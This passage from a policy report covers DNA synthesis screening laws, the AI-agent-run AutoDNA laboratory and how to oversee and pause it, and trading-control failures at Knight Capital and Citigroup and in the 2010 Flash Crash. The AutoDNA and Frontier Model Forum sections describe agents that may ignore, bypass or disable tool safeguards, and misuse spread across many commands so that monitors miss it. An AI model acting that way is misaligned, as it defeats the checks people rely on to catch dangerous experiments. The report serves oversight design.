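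Two bipartisan bills would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. The Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), was introduced by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders. It would also set up audits and adversarial tests, and order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

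The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August 2026. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", a basis that does not depend on research grants. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists the bill as before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, the first stage after introduction.

NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. In its preferred version, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test the screeners, including with AI-designed sequences. The rules would cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and sales to both American and foreign customers.

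Neither bill had passed by mid-November, when NTI set a target of passage early in the next Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that are not law by then lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Some states may act sooner. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar duties within the state, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

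A law would also last longer. NSTM-6 is an executive policy, and a later president could replace it as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 framework. The policy also calls for a review at least every four years. Frequent revision has some value in a field where software goes out of date quickly, but suppliers may hesitate to invest in a system that the next administration could drop.

### Cost and regulatory capture

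Screening costs money, and a supplier that skips it can charge less. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) called the cost "modest" but warned that voluntary screening favours the companies that avoid it. The preamble to NSTM-6 also notes this disadvantage to responsible firms. This is an argument for a universal rule that makes every supplier bear the cost, and it helps explain why major DNA makers have endorsed one.

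The policy will also mean more work for universities and the government. Esvelt expects a great deal of it to fall on the biosafety officers who oversee laboratories. NIST has to do much of its work before the policy can operate, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reported that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but pointed out that NIST has very little time and is not certain to get the money. If NIST falls behind, there may be few verified screeners when the deadlines arrive. The government would then have to postpone the rules or leave scientists with hardly anyone to buy from.

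*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, among the main challenges for American policy, along with deadlock in Congress and the need to keep rules up to date. Much of the expertise in screening belongs to companies that make DNA or sell screening software, so NIST needs their help to write good standards. Those companies might press for requirements that their own products already meet and that newcomers would struggle to satisfy.

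Performance tests offer some protection against this. If NIST tests every screener on the same hidden sequences and judges each by what it catches, a new company with better software can show that it performs better. Mehta and Hopkins also favour building on NIST's benchmarks for screening software and on international standards. They want a larger American industry of independent screening companies, which would increase competition but also create more firms with an interest in the rules.

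Gronvall's broader objection is that screening is necessary but only one of many measures, and she notes that there are routes to a dangerous pathogen that don't involve synthetic DNA. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones and would still limit the harm if screening failed. These measures cost much more than screening, and nothing in NSTM-6 prevents the government from paying for both.

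### Suppliers abroad and foreign rules

DNA is easy to send across borders, and only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers have screening arrangements that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Some of the others may screen without saying so. Governments in many poorer countries haven't yet considered the issue, and Zakaria and colleagues think this explains the lack of screening better than opposition does. If they are right, cheap software and practical help could increase screening considerably.

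Under the US policy, foreign companies that want to sell to American grant holders will have to screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that access to the US market could therefore spread screening around the world without a treaty. This is plausible for companies with many American customers, but the policy gives no incentive to screen to a supplier that sells only in its own region. Gronvall objects that the policy has force only within the United States.

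Other governments have started to act on their own. The UK issued voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding duties for companies that sell DNA, however the customer pays, so its approach is closer to the two American bills than to NSTM-6. Zakaria and colleagues also name New Zealand among the places where screening has become a central part of biosecurity policy. If several large markets adopt compatible rules, a supplier could satisfy all of them with one system, and a supplier that refused to screen would lose more customers.

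### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

NSTM-6 regulates what scientists buy, while a separate White House policy from July 2026 covers the experiments themselves. According to Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, that policy rests on three principles: some research is too dangerous to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting high-risk work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quoted these from an article by Bhattacharya.

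According to that report's headline, the policy calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, which is a weaker measure than a ban or an approval requirement. The policy exempts most work done purely on computers, so a scientist can use a biological design tool for most purposes without breaking it.

Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews. Even some who wanted tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would make it harder to know which studies the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). NIST's list of sequences could eventually make the policy clearer about dangers biologists already know, but it would help much less with an AI-designed virus unlike anything on the list.

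## AutoDNA, a laboratory run by AI agents

AutoDNA is an automated laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and operate the instruments to carry them out. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described it in Nature on 4 November 2026. Screening of DNA orders depends on scientists having to buy DNA from a supplier, but AutoDNA can make DNA itself, and the American rules on benchtop synthesisers don't bind a university in Shanghai. AutoDNA's users describe what they want in ordinary language and leave most of the laboratory work to machines, so any check on an experiment has to happen inside the laboratory.

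### What the agents do

In most earlier automated laboratories, experts set up the instruments, fixed the procedure and wrote the rules for improving it. AI helped only with separate tasks such as searching the literature or analysing data, according to 江 (2026) in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a report in China Science Daily. AutoDNA gives the whole process to a team of agents, which search the literature, choose the chemicals, design the procedure, write code for the instruments, run them and analyse the results. A central agent assigns the work and uses the results to decide what to do next. The agents run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, according to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026).

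Each laboratory instrument has its own controls, so the team reduced each one to a few simple services that an agent can request. The services for a pipette, which moves small amounts of liquid, are transfer and mix. AutoDNA coordinates more than 20 kinds of instrument this way. It can also run several users' experiments at once and switch to an equivalent machine when one is busy, according to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

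James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, wrote a commentary that Nature published with the study. He wants the industry to agree on a standard interface between agents and instruments, because otherwise every autonomous laboratory could become a custom engineering project. A shared standard would help scientists, but it would also remove an obstacle that now makes systems like AutoDNA hard to copy.

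### What the team demonstrated

In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA used DNA to store a saying attributed to Stephen Hawking, that intelligence is the ability to adapt to change. It encoded the text, made 78 strands of DNA, sequenced them and recovered the text exactly. The run took 11,382 hardware operations and about 203.5 hours, or eight and a half days.

AutoDNA also detected a virus's genetic material and found a cancer-linked mutation in a patient's sample. In another project, it improved a method of making DNA by trying different conditions until the yield matched the best published by human experts.

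People still did much of the work. They built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, and dealt with a few equipment failures (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). They also interpreted some of the results. During the long run they cleared away waste and replaced supplies, including 108 pipette tips.

Failures are hard to avoid in a run of that length. If each operation had an independent one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 11,382 operations would be about 68%:

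1 − 0.9999^11,382 ≈ 0.68.

The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. The team also didn't test whether a novice could use AutoDNA for dangerous work, or measure how much it would help one. Turner makes both points, and they are good reasons not to read the study as evidence that anyone can now make a pathogen by typing a request.

Still, practical skill has been one of the main obstacles for untrained people. The biosafety experts who tried ChatGPT agent in 2025 thought beginners would still lack it. With AutoDNA, the person who requests an experiment doesn't need to know how to handle a pipette, because the machines and the people who maintain them supply the skill. An attacker would instead need access to a well-equipped laboratory, where the staff might notice an odd request. That protection will weaken if such laboratories start taking orders from strangers over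 the internet, and the Shanghai team presents AutoDNA as a blueprint for "science as a service".

Other groups are also using AI to run experiments. Scientific American reported that a system built by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran more than 36,000 tests in two months and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark. That is about 600 tests a day, far more than a supervisor could review one at a time.

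### Operational safety and biosecurity

Before AutoDNA runs new code on real instruments, it tests the code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and checks container positions and machine settings. In one experiment, the simulation caught code that would have taken a measurement before the sample was in the instrument. Catching such errors early saves time and materials, and may prevent damage to equipment.

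But the simulation doesn't check whether anyone should do the experiment. Code for making something dangerous would pass as long as the volumes, positions and settings were right. The simulation might even help a malicious user by catching mistakes that would have ruined the experiment. "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity," Zou wrote in his commentary, which Turner quotes. Zou sees screening proposed experiments before they begin as a key safeguard.

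Reviewing an experiment is probably harder than screening a DNA order. A DNA supplier can compare a sequence with a database of dangerous ones, but many laboratory techniques are equally useful for making a vaccine and for causing harm. The reviewer would need to know what material the experiment uses, what it is meant to produce and who requested it. But agents in an automated laboratory must write out the procedure and the code before any instrument moves, so a reviewer could see a fuller plan than many human scientists write down.

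The agents that plan the experiment should not also do the review, because a user who misled them about its purpose would have misled the reviewer too. A separate program could approve routine work and send unusual requests to a biosafety specialist.

Turner also calls for access controls and records of who authorised each experiment. He wants evaluators to test the complete system, including whether its screening recognises risky or prohibited experiments before they run. These tests would have to let the agents act, since a model that refuses a dangerous question in a chat might still carry out the same work as a series of instrument commands. Evaluators could use harmless stand-ins, as researchers did when they checked AI-redesigned proteins in the laboratory.

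### The exchange between Lucks and Chen

Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, questioned whether people supervise AutoDNA closely enough. He told Nature, in remarks that Turner quotes, that the user is "not in the loop" after setting up an experiment. He said this makes the work impossible to keep track of, and that having a human in the loop is really important.

Haibo Chen, a computer scientist and co-author of the study, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan with additional guardrails, including explicit steps for human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress. Chen seems to accept most of Lucks's point. His wording suggests that the team doesn't consider the published system ready for general use without further safeguards.

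The two scientists did not specify what a person should approve. In the data storage run, AutoDNA performed an operation every 64 seconds on average, day and night. If a person had spent ten seconds approving each one, the approvals would have taken almost 32 hours. They would also have achieved little, because a person can tell almost nothing about an experiment's purpose from a single transfer of liquid.

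Approving the whole plan before it starts is more practical, but AutoDNA revises its plans as results come in, so the tenth version of an experiment may differ a lot from the one a person approved. The laboratory could require fresh approval before the agents use a new biological material, pursue a different aim or exceed agreed limits. Within those limits, a human on the loop could watch and intervene.

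A pause button depends on someone watching, though. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which uses robots and AI to make new materials, runs experiments past midnight with nobody there, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. Stopping an experiment at night in a laboratory like that requires either an alarm that reaches someone who can press the pause button remotely, or software that stops by itself when something looks wrong.

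In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey of such systems, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take over large-scale exploration and the running of experiments, while people remain central to critical judgement and accountability. That division of labour is sensible, but a person can hardly be accountable for an experiment they never saw, so the records of approval matter.

### Agents that operate biological tools

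In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, argued in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that combining an agent with biological software may create risks that are not apparent when evaluators examine either one alone. Many biological tools are hard to use, but an agent can choose the right one, prepare the data and interpret the output. Novices may therefore gain abilities that others already have, while experts may be able to design things they could not before.

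The brief also covers loss of control, because harmful activity may become harder to detect or interrupt if future agents carry out more of a biological project with less human involvement. The Frontier Model Forum calls its findings preliminary, and much of the brief is about what agents may be able to do. But it cites RAND tests in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

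According to the brief, safeguards built into a single tool are unlikely to be enough because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. It recommends coordinating protections across the AI model, the software that connects it to tools, the tools and the systems they run on. For riskier work, these protections could include restricted access, extra authorisation, logging and human review. The brief also supports DNA synthesis screening as a check outside the AI system.

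Monitoring has to change as well. A chatbot's developer can look for danger in a question and its answer, but signs of misuse by an agent may be spread over many commands, programs and requests for data. The thousands of instructions in AutoDNA's long run, for example, make sense only as parts of one project. The company that hosts the underlying model could look for such patterns and cut off a suspicious user, but not if the laboratory used an open-weight model. The Frontier Model Forum thinks open weights may increase the risk.

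### When an automated experiment can still be stopped

Intervention becomes less effective as an experiment moves from a request to a finished material:

| Stage | How someone could stop it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Refuse the user or the experiment | Nothing physical |
| Plan and code | Withhold approval | A written plan, which the user may have copied |
| Experiment under way | Pause or cancel the remaining operations | Reactions in progress and anything already made |
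| Finished material in the laboratory | Lock it away or destroy it | Data and knowledge from the experiment |
| Material outside the laboratory | Try to trace and recover it | Possibly copies that nobody can find |

A refusal can prevent all physical effects only if it comes before the first instrument moves. This is the strongest reason to screen experiments in advance, as Zou recommends. Once the run has begun, a pause can still prevent most of the harm if the dangerous step comes late and someone recognises the danger in time. A laboratory that works for outside customers could also hold back every finished product until a person has compared it with the approved plan.

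A software pause stops the robots, but chemical reactions can continue in a tube, and living cells keep dividing if they have warmth and nutrients. A culture that doubled every hour would grow 256-fold during an eight-hour pause. For some experiments the safe response would therefore be to cool, seal or destroy the sample, and the laboratory would have to plan and test that response beforehand.

AutoDNA's demonstrations were easier to halt because DNA in a tube doesn't copy itself without the right enzymes and chemicals. If the team extended the system to cells or viruses, a pause would protect much less.

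Physical containment puts barriers between the material and the outside world, such as sealed cabinets, filtered air, restricted rooms and equipment for sterilising waste. Unlike a pause, it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, and a locked cabinet still holds its contents if the software crashes or an agent ignores an instruction. But some barriers need electricity and maintenance. People also enter an automated laboratory to restock it and remove waste, and they can carry material out by accident. An AI-run laboratory that handled dangerous organisms would need the same barriers as any other, with controls that the agents could not override.

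Containment mainly protects against accidents. It does little against a customer who has obtained approval under false pretences, because the laboratory itself will pack the material and send it out through the barriers.

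## Knight Capital, 2012: forty-five minutes of unintended trading

On 1 August 2012 a software fault at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, caused the firm to trade hundreds of millions of shares by mistake. It lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy. Knight's software was making about 1,500 trades a second, whereas the AutoDNA laboratory performs about one operation a minute, which gives a person some chance to step in.

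The software followed fixed rules that Knight's programmers had written and did not use machine learning. The case is still relevant to AI trading because AI programs often pass their decisions to the same kind of software, and the limits that would have helped Knight are effective however a program chooses its trades.

### How old code came back into use

The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

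Knight handled about 10% of trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its main systems was a router called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was updating SMARS so that its customers could join a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August.

The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter originally added up the shares traded so that Power Peg would stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop if anyone switched it on. The new code reused the flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg.

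Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August the flag therefore activated the new program on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders to the exchanges and kept going after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded those orders as complete but did not pass the information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74 it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, which meant it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

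### The unread warnings and the failed repair

Knight could have found the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to send automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened. Knight had not intended them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

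When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the total exceeded it. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

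The technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

Removing the new code was a rollback, a repair that also worked for OpenAI on GPT-4o in 2025. A rollback helps only if the earlier version is sound, and Knight's contained the fault. Disconnecting SMARS would have been safer, but Knight had no rules for when staff should do so. Staff may also have been reluctant to cut off a system that handled at least 1% of American share trading.

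### Damage as rate times delay

When harm builds up steadily, the damage is the rate times the delay in stopping it. Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes works out at about $10.2 million a minute. Popper (2012), reporting for The New York Times the day after the accident, put it at about $10 million a minute, using Knight's first estimate of $440 million. At a constant rate, stopping earlier would have had these results:

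| Trading stopped after | Unwanted positions | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The positions in the table combine the shares Knight had bought and those it had sold short. Knight's loss depended on the prices at which it later closed these positions.

The real rate was probably lower at first. The failed repair increased the number of faulty servers, and large positions are harder to sell at a good price than small ones. If the loss on each share had grown in proportion to the size of the position, the total loss would have grown with the square of the time. Stopping after five minutes would then have cost only about $5.7 million:

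$460 million × (5/45)² ≈ $5.7 million.

The constant-rate table may therefore understate how much Knight could have saved by stopping early.

Reducing the delay to a few seconds requires an automatic control. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a stop linked to the $2 million limit would have acted in under a second. That limit may have been too low for an automatic cut-off in normal business. But even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the trading after about 41 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million, assuming losses grew at a constant rate. To stop it as quickly, a person would have had to notice the position, work out that it was an error and find the right system to switch off.

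### Which trades could be cancelled

Exchanges can cancel, or "break", a trade made at a clearly erroneous price, but only if the price differs from a reference price by more than a set percentage. Until 2010 exchanges could also choose a higher threshold than the rules specified. They chose 60% during the crash of 6 May 2010, and the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010) records that the unclear way they chose it added to the confusion. Exchanges then clarified the rules. After the Knight accident, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said that clearly defined rules had guided the decisions on which trades to break and had given the market certainty, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012).

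Very few of Knight's trades qualified for cancellation. The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares rose to $14.76 from the previous day's close of $3.50. Most of the distortions were much smaller. The SEC found 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so a 10% move was evidently not enough for cancellation.

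Cancelling more trades would have helped Knight at the expense of the people it had traded with. Suppose a dealer sold Knight 1,000 shares at $11 and immediately bought 1,000 from someone else at $10.90 to replace them. If the exchange later cancelled only the sale to Knight, the dealer would be left with 1,000 extra shares. If the price had fallen to $10 by then, the dealer would have lost $900 because of Knight's mistake. To avoid this, the exchange would also have to cancel the dealer's purchase, then any trades the other seller had made with the money, and so on.

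Traders would also be less willing to deal in a turbulent market if they thought the exchange might cancel their trades afterwards. The rule therefore leaves most of the cost with the firm that made the error, which is best placed to prevent it. Some counterparties made an undeserved profit, but that seems better than making them pay for a fault in someone else's software.

Knight's orders distorted the prices at which other investors traded. The SEC found that some got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. These effects were spread over many people who may never have known about them, so fully correcting them would hardly have been possible. The market as a whole was barely affected, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies closed down 0.3% that day, according to the Daily Maverick.

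Knight had to close the remaining positions and bear the loss. Its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and it survived only because other firms, including its rival Getco, put in money. The two companies merged in 2013, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). The rescue did not undo the loss. Much of the money had gone to those on the other side of the trades, so society as a whole lost less than Knight's shareholders did, whereas the release of a dangerous virus would produce no corresponding gains for others.

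### The American market access rule

The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident, and the rule had applied to Knight since 2011. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. They must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

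Knight had several checks on orders before they reached SMARS but too few on the orders that SMARS sent out. The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Power Peg was sending out thousands of orders for every one received, so even a crude comparison would have revealed the fault. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic cut-off that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build one.

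Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. But in that review it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to generate real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send out mistaken orders.

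To settle with the SEC, Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) said this was the first case under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger incentive to check their systems.

The market access rule is still in force in 2026. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, gives it a section in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*, FINRA expects brokers to set limits that suit their business and to document any changes made during the day. In June 2026 the SEC proposed removing a different rule, which protects the best quoted prices across exchanges. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation*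 (2026) lists only conforming amendments to the market access rule, which suggests that the proposal would leave that rule's pre-trade limits intact.

### The European rules and the kill switch

European law is more specific about how a firm must be able to stop trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires any investment firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which would have helped Knight's staff search for the source of the fault.

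A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades. Many of Knight's orders were filled almost at once, so cancelling those still waiting would have achieved little unless Knight also stopped SMARS from sending new ones. The regulation therefore requires firms to have arrangements that let them shut down the algorithm itself without causing disorderly trading.

Several other requirements take effect before anyone uses the switch. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. A throttle must count how often a strategy has repeated itself and disable the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a throttle would probably have stopped Power Peg within seconds. Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts arriving within five seconds of a problem. Before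 a firm starts using a new algorithm, it must limit the number of securities and exchanges and the size of the positions.

### Citigroup's error in May 2022

An error at Citigroup's London business tested controls of this kind a decade after Knight. On 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for quantity instead of the one for value. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, follows the basket through the bank's systems:

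| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket as entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks, which traders could not override | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | $163 billion |
| Still available for trading | about $25 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The automatic controls prevented a far larger accident, but Citigroup still sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. The bank lost $48 million over nearly fourteen minutes of trading, or about $3.5 million a minute, a third of Knight's rate.

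The algorithm itself worked as intended. It was supposed to spread the sales over the day, and this slow pace gave the trader time to notice the error before most of the remaining orders reached the market. The trader saw an unexpected position at 9:07, eleven minutes after approving the trade, and canceled the trade at 9:10 after several attempts.

The trader had approved the basket despite two prompts. The first listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss all the soft warnings, the kind traders may override, without scrolling down. The second showed the correct total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. Earlier, a missing data feed had caused another field to show minus 58 million, which looked like the intended trade. Human approval did little good because the most important information was easy to miss.

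Monitoring by staff also failed. The monitoring team was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees large British banks, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that a separate risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

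A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole accident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had never introduced one in London. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. Within eleven days of the error, the bank added a basket limit of $4 billion in London and restored the 5% threshold. The two regulators fined it nearly £62 million in total.

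The limits Citigroup had installed mostly worked, but the controls that relied on people reading alerts mostly failed. The accident shows that a rule requiring effective limits is not enough if a firm leaves out the most important one or sets it too loosely. It cannot show how often such controls succeed, because most of the orders they block never become public. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls before the accident. It also found that Citigroup had tested its systems separately but not how an order moved through all of them.

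### Pre-trade limits for AI trading

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published more detailed guidance on these controls, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. A review by ESMA and national regulators, following a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, had found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that these were not always robust. The briefing explains a binding regulation but is not itself binding. It states that traders must not be able to override a hard block, and recommends that overriding a soft block require some effort, such as re-entering the order.

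The briefing also asks firms to prevent loops by adding up the small orders an algorithm sends and comparing the total with the original order. Power Peg's counter did essentially this before Knight moved it in 2005.

ESMA notes that some firms now use AI, including generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), to produce trading signals that conventional software turns into orders, often without human intervention. It wants firms to account for these signals when setting their limits. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model could add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Knight's fault was in code that an engineer could read, but a retrained model's new behaviour may appear only when it trades.

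Hard limits suit AI because a cap on position size works even if nobody can explain why the model placed orders that would exceed it. They are less useful when many firms' programs react to the same signal and sell together, since each firm can stay within its own limits while the combined selling drives prices down.

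## The 2010 Flash Crash and the plans for AI trading agents

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell suddenly, then recovered most of their losses within about twenty minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Many firms' programs drove prices down together while doing roughly what their owners intended, whereas Knight Capital's losses two years later came from one firm's faulty software.

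Central banks now worry that AI agents could cause a similar fall. The Bank of England has raised the possibility of a market-wide stop for such cases. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether AI agents tend to move together.

### How the fall developed

The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The agencies' staff released their main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

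Share prices had already been falling that day amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index, so selling it is a quick way to reduce exposure to the whole market. The company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

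That rule works well if heavy trading means plenty of buyers. At first, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. At about 2:41 these firms began selling what they had bought. They also passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which increased the volume, and the mutual fund's program responded by selling faster. If the volume doubled from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program would try to sell about 3,600 in the next minute instead of about 1,800, even if no new buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

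Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and pending buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

The same company had made a sale of this size within the previous year. That time it traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May, its program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. A minimum price in the program's settings would have slowed the sale as the market fell.

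### The five-second pause

CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, had a safeguard called stop logic. Many investors place stop-loss orders, which automatically sell once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Stop logic pauses trading when a chain of these orders would push the price outside a permitted range.

It paused the E-mini at 2:45:28 for five seconds, exactly when the contract reached its low for the day, according to IFM (2011), an American institute for financial education. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. More buyers appeared, and the price began to rise soon after trading resumed.

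CME Group credits the pause with helping the recovery. It noted in testimony that futures and share prices had moved almost together until the pause, after which futures stopped falling while shares kept falling steeply. This comparison gives the claim some support, but buyers might have arrived at that price anyway, and CME had an interest in showing that its market had coped better. In an October 2010 statement, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

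Five seconds is too little time for most people to understand what is happening, but plenty for programs to send new orders. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose, so the market could evidently absorb the sale once enough buyers had returned.

The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading because such large price movements could mean that their data was wrong. With so few genuine orders left, some trades went through at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post only because they are required to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent, while some other shares sold for $100,000.

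### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had taken place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. Most trading was much less extreme, and over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

The 60% threshold treated similar investors very differently. Suppose a share was worth $40 at 2:40. Someone who then sold it at $15, a fall of 62.5%, got it back, but someone who sold at $17, a fall of 57.5%, did not, although the share was probably worth close to $40 again within minutes.

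### Disputes over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied that its trades had disrupted the market. CME Group also defended them as a legitimate hedge, noting that they made up less than 9% of the volume while the program was running and that more than half took place as prices were recovering. The point about scale is fair, but it doesn't rule out the feedback that the regulators described, because the earlier sales reached the market when buyers were scarcest.

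Others blamed high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash*, a study of records from the E-mini market, identified 16 such firms among the 15,422 traders active that day. It concluded that these firms had made prices more volatile when they responded to the heavy selling, but had not caused the crash. The data company Nanex blamed "quote stuffing", in which a trader floods an exchange with orders to slow competitors.

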